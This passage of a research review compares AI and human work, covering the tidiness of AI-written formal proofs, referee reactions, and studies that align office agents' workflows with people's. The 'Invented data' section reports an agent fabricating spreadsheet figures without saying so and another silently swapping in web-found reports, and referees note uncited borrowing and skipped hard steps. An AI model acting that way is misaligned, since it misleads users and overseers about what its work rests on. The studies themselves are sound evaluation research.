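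realised share = Σ log₂(S/A) / Σ log₂(S/G)

where both sums run over all the proofs in a collection.

Suppose an expanded proof has 100 steps, including three copies of a 12-step piece and three copies of a 17-step piece. Naming a piece and referring to it three times adds four steps but removes two of the three copies, so naming the shorter piece saves 24 − 4 = 20 steps and naming the longer one saves 34 − 4 = 30. An author who names only the shorter piece reduces the proof to 80 steps, while naming both would reduce it to 50. The author has therefore achieved log₂(100/80) = 0.32 bits of compression out of a possible log₂(100/50) = 1 bit, or 32%.

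| Collection | All proofs | Proofs without automation |
|---|---|---|
| mathlib | 73% | 86% |
| Human research projects | 61% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 31% | 55% |
| AI proof on sphere packing | 14% | 33% |

The right-hand column is the fairer comparison, because automated tactics generate repetitive passages in which no author could name anything. This restriction narrows the gap between OpenAI and mathlib from 42 points to 31. Proof length doesn't explain the gap either, since mathlib realised more among expanded proofs of similar size, at every size from 30 steps up. Aryal compiled all the collections with the same version of mathlib, and checked on nine OpenAI projects that the compilation method made almost no difference.

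The percentages make the effect sound larger than it is, because most proofs contain little repetition to remove. By Aryal's averages, repeated pieces that could have been named make OpenAI's proofs about 6% longer than necessary, compared with under 1% for mathlib. OpenAI's proofs also contain many intermediate claims that don't shorten them. Of the proofs with at least ten steps, 40% would be shorter without their intermediate claims, compared with 26% in the human research projects and 13% in mathlib. However, a claim that is used only once, as most of mathlib's are, can still help a reader follow the argument.

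The measure compares a proof with rearrangements of itself, so it shows how well the argument is organised, not whether people would come up with it. It also counts only identical repetition, so it completely misses the repetition mathematicians often avoid by proving a general lemma and applying it to different cases. The low realised share is good evidence that AI-written formal proofs are less tidy than human ones, including unpolished human ones, but it is not evidence that they use strategies foreign to human practice.

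### Proofs and counterexamples

Researchers can also compare human and AI results by whether they prove a conjecture or refute it with a counterexample, a single case where it fails. If AI systems succeeded mainly by searching through enormous numbers of cases, one might expect most of their results to be counterexamples.

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) counted solutions to the 300 open problems that mathematicians discuss most. Counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade. In *On mass-produced math*, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found a similar share in OpenAI's October release, where 78 of 372 results (21%) were counterexamples. The two counts probably overlap, so the second does not independently confirm the first.

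This is useful evidence against one simple account of how AI systems succeed, but it is a weak test of whether they work as people do. The human and AI results come from different problems, because the AI systems solved ones that people had left open. Two solvers can also produce the same proportion of proofs and counterexamples by entirely different methods.

### What mathematicians find when they read them

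In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave ten unpublished research problems to four AI systems. About 30 expert referees judged the solutions without knowing which system had written each one. They repeatedly found solutions that gave meticulous detail for routine parts but very little for the hardest steps, sometimes only an appeal to "standard arguments".

The excess detail fits the Euclid results. The neglect of hard steps would be easy to miss when comparing citations, because a step without a justification adds no citations. One system solved a problem about random differential equations with a new approach that impressed the referees. They also found that several solutions to another problem followed an earlier paper by the problem's author so closely that they reused its labels, without citing it. These findings all concern systems available in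 May 2026, and newer models may write differently.

The length of a proof can reveal little about its strategy, as the proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows. Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who produced it with Claude, released it only as Lean code, without a paper for people to read. Landymore (2026) recounts in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that Alpöge first put its length at over 250,000 pages, then said he had been joking and the real figure was 60,000. He added, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". Within days, a version followed with 76,000 lines of code, less than half a percent of the original 17 million. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that computer checks confirmed this version too, so most of the original length was not essential to the argument.

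DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, see the main departure from human practice in what happens after someone writes a proof. They argue that mathematicians come to believe a theorem only as they read, criticise, simplify and generalise it, and that they can't give this attention to hundreds of "dense, unreadable proofs" released at once. On this view, even proofs in a human style would be a problem if they arrived faster than people could absorb them. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, is much more enthusiastic about the results but shares part of the concern. He expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas in OpenAI's papers could do many new things with them, and argues for keeping human understanding central for this reason.

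Some of those ideas are recognisably human. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer describes a favourite trick, which replaces a geometric space with a related object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems use the trick and cite ideas from both papers, and Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative". A Jaccard score would treat these citations like any others. To detect what surprised Sauer, a measure would need to estimate how often mathematicians working on each problem would have thought to use the trick.

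## Office work: comparing the steps of agents and people

Office work mostly leaves a record of clicks, keystrokes and commands, and two people preparing the same report may share almost none of them. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) turned these records into short lists of named steps and compared the lists.

The study used 16 tasks, with four each in data analysis, engineering, and computation, and two each in writing and design. The tasks included matching invoices, writing a job description, and designing a logo. The researchers hired three freelancers with relevant experience for each task and let them use any software they liked, which gave 48 human trajectories. Four agents attempted every task, which gave another 64. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and two versions of the open-source coding agent OpenHands, one running on GPT-4o and the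 other on Claude Sonnet 4.

### From clicks to named steps

A recording tool saved each person's actions, with a screenshot for each. The average recording contained 5,831 actions, or 981 after the researchers merged runs of keystrokes and scrolls. Agents averaged 34 actions, partly because an agent can write an entire file in one action. ChatGPT Agent and Manus don't show their exact actions, so the researchers inferred them from the reasoning these agents display.

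The next stage divides each recording into segments. A program compares consecutive screenshots pixel by pixel and starts a new segment wherever the picture changes sharply, as when someone switches from a browser to a code editor. Zooming in on a page can also start a new segment, so a language model (Claude Sonnet 3.7) then merges neighbouring segments that belong to the same step. For example, it combines widening a column, making a header bold and adding borders into a single step, "apply formatting to data sheet".

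Finally, the language model names the sub-goal of each small group of actions, then summarises these into sub-goals for larger groups, until it reaches the whole task. Researchers can read the resulting hierarchy at any level of detail.

The published merging prompt's only criterion is whether two screens show the same software. If a person analyses data in Excel and then builds slides in PowerPoint, the work would be split into two segments, while the same work done by an agent in one terminal might count as one. The method may therefore divide human work more finely than agent work, or the reverse, depending on which tools each uses.

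### Matching two workflows

To compare two workflows, the language model pairs steps that have the same sub-goal, and the researchers correct the pairs by hand. Wang and colleagues then compute two percentages:

matching steps = matched steps in both workflows / all steps in both workflows

order preservation = matched steps that are in the same order in both workflows / all matched steps

Suppose a person and an agent each prepare a short sales report.

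| Step | Person | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find the sales files | Install software packages |
| 2 | Clean the data | Clean the data |
| 3 | Draw a chart | Write a summary |
| 4 | Write a summary | Draw a chart |
| 5 | Check the figures | – |

Three steps on each side have a match, so the share of matching steps is 6/9, or 67%. Lines connecting the matched steps cross for the chart and the summary. Only the two cleaning steps are in order, so order preservation is 2/6, or 33%. If the agent had drawn the chart before writing the summary, order preservation would be 100%.

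The first measure depends on where the steps begin and end. If the language model had split the person's cleaning into three steps and matched all of them to the agent's single step, the share of matching steps would rise to 8/11, or 73%, even though neither worker had done anything differently.

### Agreement on the main steps

Because three people did each task, Wang and colleagues could also compare people with one another.

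| Workers compared | Matching steps |
|---|---|
| Two people | 83.5% |
| Two agents | 70.2% |
| A person and an agent | 74.6% |
| A person working without AI and an agent that reached the end of the task | 84.4% |

Two people working without AI matched each other on 84.0% of steps. Agents that reached the end of a task matched these people about as often as the people matched one another, so at this level of description there is no sign that the agents depart from human practice. The lower average for all agents seems to come mainly from a form of the skill confound, in which agents that get stuck can't match the steps they never reach.

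Wang and colleagues say in their main text that human and agent workflows share 83.0% of steps. This figure appears to describe the restricted comparison in the last row, since the average over all pairs is 74.6%. They also report that matched steps were in the same order 99.8% of the time. Much of that agreement may come from the tasks, since both people and agents have to open a file before analysing it.

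Agreement was highest in engineering (90.0%), followed by computation (88.0%), data analysis (84.5%), writing (80.3%) and design (72.1%). In design, people browsed templates and moved elements around a canvas, while agents set up software and wrote web pages in HTML. The design figure was not significantly above 50%, which Wang and colleagues treat as the level expected by chance. With only two design tasks, the test had little power. There is also no particular reason for chance to be 50%. A better baseline would be the score for workflows from two unrelated tasks, which might still share steps such as finding files and checking the result.

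### The same sub-goal by different means

Agents wrote programs in 60 of 64 trajectories (93.8%), and some of the other four had got stuck before reaching the main work. They did this even for visual design. When asked to design a company's landing page, one version of OpenHands drew it with a Python imaging library and the other wrote HTML. In another design attempt, ChatGPT Agent spent many steps trying to use Figma, a graphical design program, before going back to writing code.

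Within the main steps that matched, agents shared 34.9% of the smaller steps with people who used programs, but only 7.1% with people who didn't. The same agents can therefore look almost entirely human or almost entirely unlike people, depending on how finely their work is described. Any two workflows match perfectly if each is described only as "prepare the report", and hardly any match if each is described as a list of keystrokes.

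The lower-level figures are less reliable than the higher-level ones. The 34.9% is a simple average over four agents, one of which scored 60.0% while the others scored between 20% and 30%. Without that agent, the average would be 26.5%. More importantly, Wang and colleagues give no human-to-human baseline at this level. A person who cleans data in Excel may share just as few of the smaller steps with a person who uses Python. If so, the 7.1% would show that agents work like programmers, not that they depart from human practice.

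*TerminalWorld* (2026) removes part of this difference by comparing agents with recordings of people who also worked in a terminal. The median overlap between the agents' commands and the person's was still only 21.4%. In one task that involved changing a disk image, the person created the partition entries by hand, while agents used standard disk tools. The person's method may well have been the more unusual one, but one recording per task isn't enough to tell.

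Researchers can also fix the levels of description in advance. Gubbi Mohanbabu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Computer Use Behavior Across Multiple Levels of Abstraction*, use four:

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | The physical input | A click or keypress |
| Function and consequence | What the input does to the interface | Selecting a button closes a dialog box |
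| Method | The procedure | Adding page numbers to a document |
| Goal | The intended outcome | Exporting a spreadsheet as a PDF |

Adding page numbers through a menu and adding them with a keyboard shortcut differ at the first two levels but match at the third. The language model must choose each method from a fixed list of 14. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues argue that with free-form descriptions, like those Wang and colleagues used, the same sub-goal can end up with different names in different recordings, which makes it hard to count how often people do something.

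They applied this scheme to eight sighted people, eight blind people and two agents doing the same 30 tasks. The blind participants used only the keyboard, while the sighted ones used both mouse and keyboard. The two groups' operations differed clearly, but their methods were mostly the same. An agent whose clicks and keystrokes differ from those of sighted people may therefore still be working as some people do. The agents were also closer to people in their methods than in their operations, but they made fewer corrections, sought help less often and did less to recover from problems. These differences are better evidence of a departure from human practice than differences in clicks and keystrokes, because they remain at a level where the choice of input device doesn't matter.

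### Invented data under a matching label

One task involved extracting data from images of bills. An agent that couldn't read the images made up plausible numbers and put them in a spreadsheet, and it didn't mention this even in its displayed reasoning. Another agent had trouble reading the company reports it had been given, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead.

The matching measure would probably miss the invented numbers. Wang and colleagues found that the names of an agent's steps often restated the user's instruction. In their example, the agent made up five entries, but the step's name described a script for extracting data from five receipts. A person who extracted the data would have a step with a similar name, so the two would count as a match. Someone has to compare the spreadsheet with the receipts to detect the difference.

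Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues withhold the task description from the model that labels the actions, so the labels should be less likely to repeat the instruction. But a label such as "edit" applies to both real and invented figures. Neither method records whether the information a worker enters has a source.

### People who work with AI

About a quarter of the human workflows (24.5%) involved AI tools. Most workers who used AI did so for particular steps, such as asking ChatGPT for design ideas, and their workflows matched those of people working without AI on 76.8% of steps. The rest relied on AI for the whole task and spent their time reviewing and debugging its work. Their workflows matched on only 40.3% of steps.

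By this measure, people who handed the whole task to AI departed further from unaided human practice than the agents did. That result is tentative because only about three people in the 48 recordings relied on AI for everything. It does show that the human reference depends on what tools people use. In Go, the reference needed a date because professionals had begun to copy AlphaGo. A reference for office work also needs a date, and a record of which AI tools each person used. As delegation becomes more common, an agent that works like an unaided person from 2025 could differ from how people work by then.

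### Newer agents, and a baseline for keystrokes

The agents in Wang and colleagues' study had an average success rate of 47.3%, compared with 84.6% for people, and weak visual perception explains some of what they did. Agents have improved a great deal since. In August 2026, Hu, Wang and colleagues (*Beyond Task Completion*, 2026) ran an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Pro on 84 tasks in 15 keyboard-operated, text-based programs. It succeeded in 82.9% of attempts, while six experienced terminal users succeeded in 76.4% of their first attempts. The tasks are too different from office work to measure the progress exactly, but the results show that an agent's differences from people no longer have to come from being worse at the task.

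Hu and colleagues also compared the sequences of keys. One of their measures counts the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other:

similarity = 1 − edits / length of the longer sequence

On a scale from 0 to 100, the median similarity between two people's key sequences was 28.6, and between a person's and the agent's it was 34.1. When the researchers grouped the keys into four classes and compared sequences by their longest shared subsequence, the figures were 62.7 and 60.1. The differences were not significant on these or two related measures, so the agent's key sequences were about as close to a person's as another person's were.

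Yet the agent's habits clearly differed from people's. Letters, numbers and symbols made up 73.6% of its keystrokes, compared with 42.6% for people, who used a larger share of theirs to move around the screen (42.4% against 14.2%) and to delete (8.2% against 0.9%). Comparing sequences in pairs barely shows this difference because people's exact sequences vary so much.

Repeated runs of the agent were also much more alike than different people's attempts, with similarities from 74 to 86 across the four measures. The fairest comparison would be with one person repeating a task, but people learn between attempts. Even so, thousands of copies of this agent would follow much more similar steps than thousands of people would.

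### Behavioural traits in thousands of trajectories

Three people per task are too few to train a human-policy model like those in MindGym. There are far more recordings of agents. For *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 345,667 trajectories. After filtering and sampling, they analysed 27,803 of them, from 80 models.

A language model labelled the behaviours in each step, such as planning, reasoning or executing. The researchers computed 211 features from these labels, including how often an agent plans straight after evaluating something. A dictionary-based program added 107 features of the agents' wording. The researchers then adjusted every feature for the task and for the harness, the software that connects a model to its tools. They kept a feature only if it was stable within a task, was consistent across tasks and differed between models.

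Factor analysis, which looks for groups of features that rise and fall together, produced six traits from the remaining 79 features: planful, deliberate, talkative, responsible, energetic and absolutist. The names can be misleading; for example, a "responsible" model writes as if working alongside the reader, with words like "we" and "please", but the trait doesn't measure whether the model fabricates data. Newer models tended to be more planful (a correlation of 0.42 with release date), and more planful models tended to succeed more often (0.38).

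The study has no human comparison group. Adding one would require new recordings and a new selection of features with people included, because Zhao and colleagues chose features on which models differ from one another. If all 80 models shared a habit that people lack, such as solving every problem with code, this selection would have excluded the corresponding feature.

The labels also come from text that agents write as they work. People would have to think aloud to produce something similar, which might change how they work. People and agents would need to share some interfaces too, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Otherwise, researchers couldn't separate the effect of the interface from the effect of being human.

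The study required at least ten trajectories from each model in each of at least two types of task. Applying the same rule to people would require at least 20 recordings per person, or 1,600 for 80 people, whereas Wang and colleagues had 48 recordings. A possible starting point is TheAgentCompany, a collection of simulated office tasks. It supplied most of Wang and colleagues' tasks and 330 of the trajectories that Zhao and colleagues analysed.

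In a smaller project, *Agent trajectories as programs*, Oderinwale (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of ten agents had produced a trajectory, based on the agents' procedures. It was right 85.7% of the time. Human programmers could be added as an eleventh category. If the classifier often mistook their recordings for those of some agent, that would be evidence that the agent's procedures were within the human range.

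### Graphs of software repairs

In *Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) represent each attempt to fix a bug as a graph. Every distinct action, such as viewing a particular file, is a node. One kind of edge joins each action to the next, so an agent that repeats an earlier action creates a loop. Another kind follows the structure of the code, from directories to files to blocks within a file.

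Fixed rules then label each action as locating the bug (L), patching the code (P) or validating the patch (V). Running a test counts as locating before the first edit and as validating afterwards. In one example, two agents fixed the same bug in different ways, which a comparison of their almost identical patches would not have shown. The first agent's sequence was L₅P₅LPV, meaning that it took five actions to locate the bug and five to patch it, then did one more of each before running a test. The second agent's sequence was L₆P, meaning that it submitted its patch without testing it.

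Liu and colleagues analysed 4,000 runs by two agents, each paired with four language models. Failed runs generally had larger graphs with more loops, and graphs also tended to grow with the estimated time a person would need to fix the bug. The study's only two human references are these time estimates and the plan that the designers wrote into the agents' instructions. An agent that skips validation violates the plan, but programmers may skip it too, and the study has no recordings of programmers for comparison.

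A human group would be easier to add here than to the study of traits. The rules work from commands and file names, so programmers fixing the same bugs would not have to think aloud. But people do much of their searching by scrolling and reading in an editor, and the rules would have to cover those actions or they would understate the effort people spend locating bugs. In *Graphectory Viewer*, which describes a tool for exploring these graphs, Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand (2026) acknowledge that the rules are specific to one domain, so office work would need a new set.

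Researchers can still compare results when they have no recordings of people working. Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour*, compared agents' patches with the reference patches supplied with the bugs. Even failed attempts changed the right files in 72–81% of cases. In one case, the agent's patch worked, but the reference patch also moved duplicated logic into a shared function. AI-written formal proofs are untidy in a similar way.

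### A language model as the matcher

Wang and colleagues used the same language model to merge segments, name steps, check the names and match the workflows. They compared its checks with human judgments and found a chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) of 0.64 for one check and 0.78 for the other. They don't report agreement for the matching, although every alignment score depends on it. They corrected the matches by hand, which helps, but they don't report how much the corrections changed or whether two people would have made the same ones.

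The checks were also lenient. The model judged whether a step's actions fitted the step's name, with instructions to answer yes if the actions were an attempt to make progress or if it received no actions.

A lenient matcher would raise both the human-to-human and human-to-agent scores, so comparing against the human-to-human baseline partly corrects for the leniency. But if both scores are pushed toward 100%, any real difference between them shrinks. The errors may also differ between agents and people. Agents often state what they are trying to do, while people just click, so the model has more text to help it give an agent's step the expected name.

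Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues tested their labels more directly. On 30 recordings, the language model agreed with a human annotator on 77–87% of actions, depending on what it was labelling. In 6.6% of its 136 errors in identifying methods, the model and the annotator divided the work in the same place but named the method differently. In the rest, they divided the work in different places. Language models therefore seem fairly good at recognising a procedure but less good at deciding where it starts and stops. Differences in those boundaries can change a matching score, as in the sales report.

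Zhao and colleagues' labels are much less reliable. On 56 steps, the language model and one human annotator had an overall kappa of 0.30. Kappa was only 0.22 for planning and 0.14 for reasoning, the labels that the planful and deliberate traits mainly depend on. The model found planning in 22 steps and the annotator in 11. The resulting features were very stable from one half of the data to the other, but a labeller that consistently made the same mistake would also produce stable features. The traits do distinguish between models, but it is less certain that they measure planning and deliberation.

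Fixed rules avoid this kind of disagreement, though they can be consistently wrong. Under the rules for software repairs, a test that an agent runs after its first edit counts as validation even if the agent is looking for a second bug.

A useful test would be to have two people independently match steps in the same sample of office workflows, without knowing which workflows came from agents. Researchers could also give the language model two workflows from unrelated tasks to see how many steps it matches by mistake. To see how many matches it misses, they could give it two workflows that it had derived separately from the same recording. If agreement between those two were only 85%, for example, the 84.4% agreement between people and agents would be about as high as this method can measure.
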